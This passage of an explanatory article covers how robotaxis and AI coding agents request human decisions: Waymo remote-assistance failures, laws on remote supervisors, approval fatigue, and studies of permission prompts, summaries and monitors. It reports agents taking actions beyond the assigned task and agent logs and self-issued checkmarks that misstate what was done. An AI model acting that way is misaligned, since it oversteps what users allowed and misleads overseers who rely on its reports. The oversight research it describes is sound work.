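The operators clearly couldn't keep up, but an invented example shows why hiring more of them isn't the best remedy. Suppose 500 cars each drive for two minutes between dark traffic lights and ask for confirmation at every one. Twenty certified operators take 20 seconds per answer, so together they can handle 60 requests a minute. Each car therefore gets an answer once every 8.3 minutes on average (500 / 60). It spends two minutes of that time driving, six minutes waiting in the queue, and 20 seconds with an operator.

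| Change | Average wait in the queue |
|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes |
| Twice as many operators | About 2 minutes |
| Each answer takes 10 seconds instead of 20 | 2 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark light in five | Almost none |

Reducing the number of requests works best because the operators were answering the same question repeatedly. Somebody who knew about the power cut could have answered it once for the whole district. Waymo can now do this by marking an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the requests they send. It has also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights.

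So the missing context was on the car's side. Each car had information about the light in front of it but apparently not about the outage across the district. Nothing in the filing suggests that operators misunderstood the question or lacked a suitable answer.

The cars made the problem worse by waiting for answers. Waymo's cars usually settle a question themselves while a request is open, but according to the filing, they were designed to wait at the dark traffic lights until an operator had dealt with the request. If a car must wait for advice, the advice works like a permission, so the service needs a plan for late answers. For instance, after a minute the car could look for a place to pull over away from the junction. Letting it drive on would clear the road sooner but remove the check that the request was meant to provide.

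### A wrong "No" in Austin

The request in Austin did get an answer, but the answer was wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop for such a bus on this kind of road. The first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way. It sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

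The operator, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus during the stop, and there was no crash.

Markey's office asked whether the operator held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. The office's concern about licences was with Waymo's operators in the Philippines, and this operator worked in Michigan. The delay to Waymo's American centres is usually a fraction of a second. That could matter if the bus had extended its stop arms just as the operator answered, but the car had already stopped for the bus and other vehicles had gone by.

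The operator may have had a poor view of the bus's signals, even though the morning was clear and the stop arms were on the side facing the car. Three of the passing vehicles used the lane between the car and the bus, so they could have hidden the signals for a moment. Seeing other drivers pass might also have led the operator to think the bus wasn't loading. The NTSB hasn't published what was on the operator's screen, so it's unclear whether the video was good enough.

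The wording of the question is a more visible weakness, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. An operator who recognised the bus but missed the signals would answer "No", and so would one who saw flashing lights but mistook the vehicle for something else. The answer therefore gave the car no indication of which part the operator doubted.

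The question also doesn't mention what the car will do with the answer. "No" sounds like a description of the scene, but here it allowed the car to pass a bus that was loading children. The options under the van's list state their consequences for this reason. A safer request could ask, "Are the red lights flashing or the stop arms out?" and give these choices:

| Answer | What the car does |
|---|---|
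| Yes | Waits until the bus turns off its signals |
| No | Drives past the bus |
| Can't tell | Waits and asks another operator |

A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" causes a short wait, so Waymo could require a second operator to confirm every "No" about a school bus. If each operator wrongly answered "No" in 1 case out of 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, both would do so in 1 out of 10,000. The real improvement would be smaller, since a car blocking the view could mislead both operators, but the second check would add only a few seconds.

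There is no sign that a shortage of operators contributed, but the NTSB's account doesn't include how long the operator took, so the operator may have hurried. Waymo measures its operators on both correctness and handling time, and a company that puts too much weight on handling time will get quick answers to questions that need more thought.

The car's own safeguard also failed. The car stopped because it had detected a possible school bus, then drove off after receiving a one-word answer. A factual answer is harder for the car to reject than an unsafe path, because the car requested the answer when it couldn't establish the fact itself. The lane past the bus may also have been physically clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong.

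Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. The Austin case supports him. The car and the operator together passed the bus illegally, even though Waymo can correctly say that the operator only gave information and the car did all the driving.

One wrong answer can't explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a month before the incident, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off before it had turned off its signals. Waymo had already updated the software of every affected car. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry in November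 into whether the update worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

Nobody has published how many of those incidents involved a remote operator. If most did, Waymo should improve the question it asks operators and the training it gives them. If few did, the fault lies mainly in the software, and a better question would prevent very few of them. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its findings in March.

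The Austin operator's mistake became public because the school district reported the incidents and the bus had cameras that record passing traffic. Few wrong answers are recorded or reported this way. If an operator wrongly tells a car that the van is waiting in traffic, the passenger loses ten minutes and probably never learns why. People notice correct answers even less, so we can learn from these two cases how a request can fail, but not how often requests fail.

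### What the law requires of a request

German law comes closest to requiring a set of options. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, like the robotaxi behind the van. The vehicle must stop safely, propose possible manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor" and supply data for judging the situation. Under section 1f, the supervisor assesses the manoeuvre and authorises it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic.

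Under the Act, the supervisor must thus have context before approving a manoeuvre. If the only camera view of the oncoming lane is blocked, the supervisor cannot properly let the car cross the line, however sensible the proposal looks. The Act does not specify how many manoeuvres the vehicle should propose, how often one of them must be acceptable, or whether the screen may mark one as recommended.

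For some other problems, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. According to Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, the draft law said that the supervisor may release a manoeuvre, specify one or deactivate the vehicle, while the vehicle plans and carries out all the steering. The draft German regulation on remote driving, published by the European Commission (2024), left these sections of the Act unchanged, so remote assistance and remote driving have separate rules.

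Section 1e might not have helped in Austin, because the car there asked whether the rule applied, not for permission to break it. After the answer "No", it had no basis for treating passing the bus as illegal. A duty to propose manoeuvres is better suited to the van case, where the car has identified the solid line, than to cases where a car can't reliably identify what is in front of it.

The Act, as published by Germany's justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz), defines the supervisor as a natural person. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, asks the government in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to let a company fill the role, with clearly assigned tasks for its staff. This would suit a service like Waymo's, where any qualified operator who is free takes the next request. It could also make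 the company responsible for any badly worded question it wrote, though there is a risk that no individual would feel responsible for the answer.

French rules from 2021 also allow the system to propose manoeuvres. An authorised person outside the vehicle may approve a proposed manoeuvre, or may order, change or interrupt one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on the company. It provides for licensed operators of journeys with nobody in charge on board, and makes them responsible for detecting and dealing with problems, but leaves the detailed duties to regulations. Depending on those regulations, a British company could have more freedom than a German one to choose between asking a question, offering a list of options and proposing a plan.

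The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Aurora and Waymo say they follow a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, under which a remote assistant may advise the vehicle but not drive it. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it complied with the practice. The Austin mistake soon afterwards shows that a remote assistant can stay within the role of an adviser and still give dangerous advice.

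Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill covering remote operators' location and qualifications, signal delay, and what companies must report. The rules on location and delay would probably have made no difference in Austin, where the operator was in Michigan, or at the dark traffic lights in San Francisco, where the cars were waiting for a free operator. The reporting rules could help more if they require companies to count operators' wrong answers as well as crashes.

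## AI agents that stop to ask their users

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act on a computer, for example by editing files, running commands or sending emails. It may work alone for twenty minutes and then stop because it needs permission or a decision. Its user has been doing something else and, like a remote operator, has to work out what is going on before answering.

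Suppose a developer at an online shop tells an agent to stop customers from getting the newsletter twice. The agent finds that 1,240 customers have two entries in the shop's database, and it asks for approval before deleting the second entry for each. Whether the developer makes a good decision depends a lot on how the request presents the deletion.

### Approving an action or picking an answer

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, uses both common forms of request. The first, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, is a request for permission to use a tool, for example to run a command or delete a file. The agent pauses and shows the user the tool's name and exact input. The simplest version accepts only a yes or a no. A fuller version lets the user edit the command before it runs, approve all matching commands in future, or refuse and suggest something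 else.

In the second form, the agent asks one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four answers. It can add a preview where a picture helps, for instance of a page layout. Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" field for free text because the prepared answers won't always cover what people want. Spring (2026), which makes tools for Java programmers, offers its own version, also with two to four answers per question.

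An approval prompt shows the user exactly what will run, but not necessarily why or what effect it will have. A multiple-choice question can give the purpose and the alternatives, but only as the agent describes them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found 31 cases in which an approval prompt showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. Even an experienced programmer can't tell from a short command what a long script it runs will change.

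### How often agents ask and users agree

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code stops, using 500,000 completed turns. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Clarifying a vague request accounted for 13% and getting approval for 11%. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A Claude model sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. They probably leave out most routine permission prompts, which appear mid-turn.

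According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run commands but reject 39% of its plans. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Plans also give people more to disagree with.

The same article reports a more worrying experiment, in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

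The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with its automated check. And testers who click faster reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

Users' own accounts are only a little more reassuring. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

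### Why frequent prompts lose their value

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue: after many prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue does most harm when nearly all the prompts are harmless. Call *d* the share of prompts that contain a dangerous action, *c* the chance that the user catches it, *H* the time the damage would cost and *t* the time spent on each prompt. Prompting then saves time on average if

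*d* × *c* × *H* > *t*

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the damage would take eight hours to repair. At the 17% catch rate from early in a session, each prompt saves 4.9 seconds on average, which justifies a three-second glance. At the later rate of 5%, it saves only 1.4 seconds, less than the glance takes. If designers could remove nine out of ten prompts, all of them harmless, one in 100 of the rest would be dangerous, and each would save about 49 seconds on average at the higher catch rate. As with the vehicles, this calculation doesn't cover harm to people, such as leaking customers' addresses.

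Some unnecessary approval requests are easy to remove. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the agents' standing instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." The researchers replaced it with a sentence limiting approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. Needless approval requests then fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 test episodes, while necessary ones hardly changed (1,030 and 1,015). Both models tested were small, and larger ones might have handled the vague sentence better.

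Another solution is to let a second model approve the safe actions. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found that most either prompted users frequently or relied on an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control. They argue that an agent should make clear when a model is deciding. Otherwise, a user who sees no prompt can't tell whether the agent did nothing risky or did something risky that a reviewer approved.

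Fewer prompts don't necessarily make people stricter, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond the assigned task.

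| How the agent got permission | Average prompts per person | Share of the seven extra actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approved some and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user first set rules for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because people chose "ask" for 81% of them. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the extra actions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so this experiment can't show whether fewer prompts help over a long working day. Actions "beyond the task" can also be welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight.

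### Do clarifying questions improve the work?

An agent that doesn't ask about an unclear instruction guesses what it means. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents with ambiguous instructions, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Other agents notice that an instruction is unclear but ask the user only for more details, without saying which details are missing.

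Good questions seem to help AI agents do better work. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 700 software tasks with incomplete descriptions and found that a useful question must be relevant to the task and one the user can answer. For example, someone who reports a broken checkout page can describe what happened but may not know which function failed. The researchers trained a model to ask questions that met both conditions, and the coding agent's work improved. Extra questions took effort without improving the result.

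*CONTRA* (2026) describes a similar filter, which keeps a question only if different answers would lead to code that behaves differently. Nearly the same test applies when choosing which facts to send to a remote operator. In an evaluation with four coding agents, the filter balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods did.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it judges when to ask, because an agent that queried every instruction would catch 100% of the vague ones but be very annoying to use. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear.

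Much of this evidence comes from simulated users. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, nine models each get the same 100 software projects and put their questions to another model that plays the client. Such tests can show whether an answer improves the software, but a simulated client never gets bored, misreads a question or is away when one arrives.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested the timing of requests with 48 people, who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. People checked the work only at the end in one condition, and also at a few points along the way in the other. The intermediate checks cut total time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. An early mistake can spoil every step that depends on it, so catching it sooner leaves less to redo. Zhou and colleagues didn't recommend checking every step, which one participant in an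 earlier study said would be more work than doing the task alone.

### Summaries that catch errors, and summaries that reassure

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how more context affects an approval decision. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoice rows.

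Eighty people each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
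| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising them around the consequence probably saved about five seconds compared with the log, but the results are compatible with anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 out of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

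Even with the barest screen, people in Hossain and colleagues' study refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The commands, the people and the situation all differed. Hossain and colleagues' participants only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers were busy coding and met one dangerous command among many harmless ones.

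Suppose 1 request in 100 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the experiment. Over 1,000 requests, replacing the barest screen with the fullest would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and take nearly five hours longer. That may be worthwhile for sending files to outsiders or deleting customer data, but not for renaming a draft.

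Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, got a less encouraging result when people checked finished work. Twelve people judged whether an agent's answers were correct. For half the answers they had the usual log of steps, and for the rest an improved version that also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Accuracy hardly changed, as they judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the log and 37 of 48 with the improved version. They found errors faster with the improved version, in 230 seconds instead of 271.

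The improved version also made people who accepted an incorrect answer more confident. They rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the log. The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so an unmet requirement still got a green tick if the agent had wrongly counted it as met.

This may partly explain why the two studies had different results. Hossain and colleagues' summaries were always correct, and each linked to the events it was based on. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people would notice an incorrect summary, and they warn that a confident but incorrect one could cause automation bias.

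### Two requests about the database

For the shop's duplicate customers, a bare approval prompt might look like this:

> Run this command?
>
> DELETE FROM customers WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM duplicates)
>
> Approve / Deny

The developer can see that the command will delete some customers, but not how many, or whether this is the live database or a test copy. The command also doesn't show that deleting a customer automatically deletes that customer's orders, which is the worst effect and comes from a rule someone set up in this shop's database years ago.

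A "Deny" button isn't much better. Salerno and colleagues point out that a refusal can mean "don't do this" or "don't solve the problem this way at all", and a single button doesn't show which one the user means.

A better request would be:

> You asked: "Stop customers getting the newsletter twice."
>
> 1,240 customers have two entries in the live database, so they receive two emails. The agent is about to delete the second entry for each.
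>
> This would also delete 86 orders. The last backup is from 2 am, and restoring it would lose today's orders.

| Option | What the developer reads beneath it |
|---|---|
| Mark the second entries as inactive | Deletes nothing. One command reverses it. |
| Skip repeated addresses when sending | Leaves both entries in the database. |
| Delete the second entries | Also deletes 86 orders. Makes a fresh backup first. |
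| Something else | Opens a text field. The agent waits. |

The original instruction comes first because the developer may have forgotten its exact wording, and it shows that nobody asked for a deletion. The message then gives the reason and the consequences, including how hard the deletion would be to undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing this in every permission prompt, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. The exact command should still be one click away.

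The options don't mention that the extra emails will stop, because all three would stop them. None is marked as recommended, because the developer has time to compare them and a wrong choice could destroy orders.

The numbers should come from the database, not from the agent's description of it. The software around the agent can run the deletion on a copy, count what it removes, and get the time of the last backup from the backup system. If the agent wrote the message unaided without having checked the orders, the 86 would be missing.

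The request takes about 25 seconds to read, which would be far too long for routine commands, but actions like this one should be rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a day would make about four such requests, which would take less than two minutes to read in total. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on) themselves, even with its automated check.

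### What carries over from the vehicles

A good request has the same basic content in the database example as in the van example, including a way to reject all the options. But a software agent can often wait, whereas the robotaxi behind the van is blocking a lane. Claude Code can stay paused indefinitely, or shut down and resume when the answer arrives. The developer can therefore spend 25 seconds reading, ask a colleague about the orders, or leave the question until after a meeting. The agent can also collect several questions and ask them together. Some agents have less time, such as one repairing a website during an outage.

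The database keeps changing while the agent waits for an answer. If the developer answers the next morning, the deletion may affect 1,260 duplicates and 90 orders. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact action the person reviewed and checking again if its details change. Here the command would stay the same while its effect grew, so the software should also repeat the count before deleting anything.

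A coding agent's possible actions are harder to list than a car's. A robotaxi can wait, pass or turn round, so designers can prepare a button for each in advance. A coding agent can write almost any command, so it usually has to come up with the options on the spot, and nobody can know beforehand how well they will cover the situation. Designers could still prepare a few standard alternatives for common dangers. Before any deletion, for example, the agent might offer to make a backup first, hide the data instead, or leave it alone.

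A list of options also saves a developer less time than it saves a remote operator. An operator who rejects every option has to draw a path, but a developer can type "just mark them inactive" in a few seconds, which is quicker than reading the table. The list is mainly useful to a developer who hadn't thought of marking the entries as inactive. Making the options different from one another therefore matters more than making them quick to click.

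An agent's user also knows things that a remote operator doesn't, because the user set the task. Anthropic notes that an agent can look up some missing facts itself, but only the user can settle questions of preference or intent. The agent should count the duplicates itself, but it needs to ask the developer whether the shop wants to keep them.

The most serious difference is that the agent writes both the explanation and the options. A remote operator can check the stated reason against the video, but the developer may have only the agent's text, and a mistake in it can affect every option. Suppose the agent treats two entries with the same email address as one person, but some pairs are a father and son who share an address. Marking the second entry as inactive, which the request describes as the harmless choice, would lock the son out of his account. If the request showed three of the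 1,240 pairs, with names, the developer might notice the mistake.

People can believe an agent's log even when it is wrong. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, a participant accepted a log that recorded three items in a shopping cart, although the cart held only two.

An independent record of the agent's actions is the nearest equivalent to the operator's video. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built records each action and where each file came from, and does not use the agent's own description. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe requests and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate ones. Of the 80 unsafe requests that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 with a complete record but only 51 when part of the record was missing. The screen should also show when information is missing. If nobody has counted the orders, "Orders affected: unknown" gives the developer a reason to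 check before choosing to delete.

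## Testing a request before it is used

Although the request for the van looks reasonable, operators might skip the second of the message's three sentences or click "Wait" because it is the first of the four options. A company can find this out before launch by showing operators recorded scenes and comparing different versions of the request.

Most of the scenes should be a random sample of the service's own requests, with some rare and dangerous ones added, such as a school bus loading children. Designers who pick scenes from memory will probably test the request on the problems they had in mind when they wrote it.

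### Agreeing on the right answers first

Before the test, several experienced operators should watch each recording and separately sort the possible actions into acceptable, wasteful and dangerous. For the van, passing on the left is acceptable, waiting ten minutes is wasteful, and labelling the van as free space is dangerous. These experts also need the later footage, which shows whether the van was parked. But participants shouldn't be marked down for an answer that only the later footage shows to be wrong.

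Some scenes have no single right answer, like the isolated storm that pilots in Layton and colleagues' study passed on either side. If the experts disagree about a scene, the testers can accept both answers or drop the scene. They have to decide which before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever most people chose.

The test then needs four measurements:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
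|---|---|
| Speed | Time from the request appearing to an answer the experts accept |
| Quality | Shares of acceptable, wasteful and dangerous answers |
| Awareness | Questions about the scene during an unannounced pause |
| Workload | NASA-TLX after each block of requests |

Time to the first click is a poor measure of speed. Suppose people answer one version in 20 seconds and get 75% right, and answer another in 26 seconds and get 95% right. If a wrong answer wastes three minutes, each request takes an average of 65 seconds with the first version and 35 with the second. Averaging the times for only the correct answers doesn't solve this, because a version that makes people fail the hard scenes would look fast.

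In the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers report scores on scales of 20, 21 or 100 points, so the questionnaire works best for comparing versions of a request within one test.

### Pausing the task to ask questions

An operator can choose the right answer by luck, so a test should also check what they knew. The usual method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. The simulation stops without warning, the screen goes blank, and the participant answers questions about the scene. Testers compare the answers with what was really there. For the van, they could test perception by asking whether anyone was in its driver's seat, understanding by asking why the robotaxi had stopped, and prediction by asking what the robotaxi would meet if it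 pulled out now.

Asking people how aware they felt is much easier but less informative. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. Most of those that compared self-ratings with SAGAT scores found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just done well may rate their awareness higher.

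Researchers still rely on people's ratings of their own awareness. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored a ground vehicle and a drone through pictures, vibrations or both. They rated their awareness higher when they had vibrations, but the ratings don't measure whether they knew more about the hazards. The study also reports a stable link between workload and the demands of the situation, partly because the awareness questionnaire includes questions about how demanding the situation was.

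The evidence for SAGAT is stronger. It detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. But Moens and colleagues point out that the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticised one of her analyses for selecting statistically significant results, which makes effects look larger than they are.

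Moens and colleagues recommend these rules for the pauses:

- Give participants three to five practice trials.
- Wait at least three minutes before the first pause, then leave three to six minutes between pauses.
- Pause at least two or three times per scenario, at random moments, for no more than two minutes each.
- Ask about 10 to 15 questions per pause, with the displays hidden.

These rules don't suit a single remote request, which is usually over in less than a minute. Testers could instead simulate a 20-minute shift with a stream of requests and pause it three times, each time about ten seconds after a request opens. They should leave the interrupted requests out of the speed and quality results, because people have time to think during the pause and may learn from the questions what to look for.

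Testers can also ask questions without pausing the task. This method detected expected differences in only 64% of studies, and it harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for these effects. None of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found either effect. However, *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* warns that SAGAT's interruptions could be a problem on real roads.

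### Questions that don't give away the answer

Good questions are hard to write. Mutzenich wrote 48 for her driving films and tried them on 12 people. Sixteen were too easy (at least ten people answered correctly), and three were too hard. An easy question can't distinguish a good request from a bad one because nearly everyone answers it correctly whichever request they get.

People could answer some questions, such as "Why might the sun present a hazard in the next few seconds?", without watching the film. Mutzenich changed that one to ask why the driver should leave a large space to the car in front, which people could answer only if they had noticed the glare. She also replaced yes-or-no questions because people could get half of them right by guessing.

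Other questions had two true answers. One asked what the pedestrians on the right were doing with their car, but one pedestrian was de-icing it and another was getting in. The new version asked only about the driver standing on the road. Some participants didn't know what a motorway gantry was, so their wrong answers measured vocabulary more than awareness.

The three levels of awareness also proved hard to separate. Mutzenich asked what was unusual about a bus stop, expecting people to say that a car had parked in it. Some replied that it was a wooden hut, which was also true. She had intended the question to test understanding, but in the final version it counted as a test of perception.

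She then analysed which questions the same people tended to get right in her rear-view experiment. The questions fell into four groups: the surroundings, hazards, driving actions, and other road users. Each group mixed the three levels, so Mutzenich suggests that tests which separate the levels may not suit driving. The evidence is fairly weak, since the four groups explained only 36% of the variation in the answers. Moens and colleagues, however, advise against combining scores from different levels. Designers can avoid the dispute by reporting each question separately, since they mainly need to know whether operators missed, say, the courier.

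Getting a separate result for each question requires many answers. According to Mutzenich, Endsley advises asking each question 30 to 60 times per condition. If each pause uses a random half of a set of 20 questions, each person is asked each question an average of 1.5 times over three pauses. Testing one version of the request would then take 20 to 40 people.

### Which facts matter for a safe takeover?

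A SAGAT score can give the colour of a billboard the same weight as an overtaking car. Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) tried to correct this in *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*. They drew on earlier research to list 56 facts a driver might know when roadworks force a lane change and 62 for an accident. In an online survey, 78 people rated how important each fact was for a safe takeover.

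Another 32 people then sat in a driving simulator and read on a phone or tablet for about ten minutes while the car drove itself. The car requested a takeover and started a countdown. Shortly before the countdown ended, the simulation stopped and participants answered 21 questions. When it resumed, they drove through the scene.

Schwindt and colleagues calculated one awareness score that counted all questions equally and another that gave more weight to the important ones. Neither score correlated with how well people drove afterwards, as measured by collisions, reaction time, steering, acceleration and braking. The researchers suggest that the scenes may have been too easy, the driving measures unsuitable or the group too small.

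The group was too small to detect a moderate link reliably, since with 32 people a true correlation of 0.3 would reach statistical significance only about 40% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies that found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. The pause may also have obscured the link. It could last nearly six minutes, and a question about whether a lane change was necessary could have prompted drivers to consider one.

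Knowing some individual facts did correlate with how people drove. For example, people who knew a vehicle was beside them in the accident scene took over earlier, while those who knew the speed limit took over later. But with 21 questions, eight driving measures and two scenes, there were 336 possible correlations, and about 17 would be significant by chance. Schwindt and colleagues report seven significant correlations, so these results are a poor guide to what a request should contain.

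People mostly noticed what the survey had rated as important. They answered about 71% of the most important questions correctly in both scenes, but 43% of the least important ones in the accident scene and 14% in the roadworks scene. A test of the van request should therefore include questions about the courier and the oncoming lane, but not about the colour of the van.

### Separating the reason from the list

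A company may want to replace a bare request, which operators answer by drawing a path, with one that gives a reason and offers a set of options. If it compares only these two versions and the new one is better, it won't know which addition helped. A two-by-two experiment also tests each addition alone. All four versions use the same video, map and scenes, and each participant is randomly assigned to one version.

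Suppose the average times to a correct decision come out like this:

| | No reason | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Free input | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Option set | 30 seconds | 26 seconds |

In this invented example, giving the reason with free input saves ten seconds, and so does offering the option set without a reason. Using both saves 14 seconds, not 20, because a person can already partly guess why the car has stopped from a list containing "Pass on the left". A company that could afford only one of them would get most of the benefit from either.

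Everyone contributes to both comparisons, so the design needs fewer participants. Checking whether the savings from the reason and the list overlap takes more data, because detecting a difference between two savings requires about four times as many decisions as detecting an average saving of the same size.

Free input must include everything an operator can do in the real service, such as calling a passenger or asking a colleague. Otherwise, the list may perform better only because free input leaves out some of those actions.

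### Adding mistakes on purpose

An experiment with only correct requests can't show what happens when the software is wrong. Testers should add scenes with one deliberate mistake each:

| Mistake | Example with the van | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reason | "Stopped in traffic", although the van is parked | The same scene with the correct reason |
| Missing best option | No "Pass on the left" | The same scene with the full list, and with free input |
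| Wrong recommendation | A green frame round "Wait behind the van" | The same list without a frame |

Testers should show the two versions of a scene to different people, because anyone who has already watched the courier leave the van knows that it is parked. Once testers know the effect of each mistake alone, they can test the mistakes together, because in real use a wrong reason will often produce a list without the best option.

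The mistakes have to be rare. People who find one in every second request will soon start checking everything, which operators are unlikely to do after weeks of correct requests. One wrong reason among 30 requests is more realistic, but each participant then makes only one decision about a wrong reason.

### How many decisions are enough?

Suppose operators choose wrongly in 10% of requests when the reason is right, and the company wants to know whether a wrong reason raises this to 25%. The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

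*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 gives 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the rise is real, four out of five such experiments would detect it. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2775 / 0.0225, or 97. A slightly more exact version gives 100. Smaller effects need many more decisions, for example about 680 per group for a rise from 10% to 15%.

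The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but ten decisions by one person aren't, because a careless operator may repeat the same mistake. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same problem with patients from the same practice. If all the patients in a practice were identical, measuring more than one would add no information.

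To correct for this, testers multiply the number of decisions by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of decisions per person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). Starting from 100 independent decisions, each group would need this many people:

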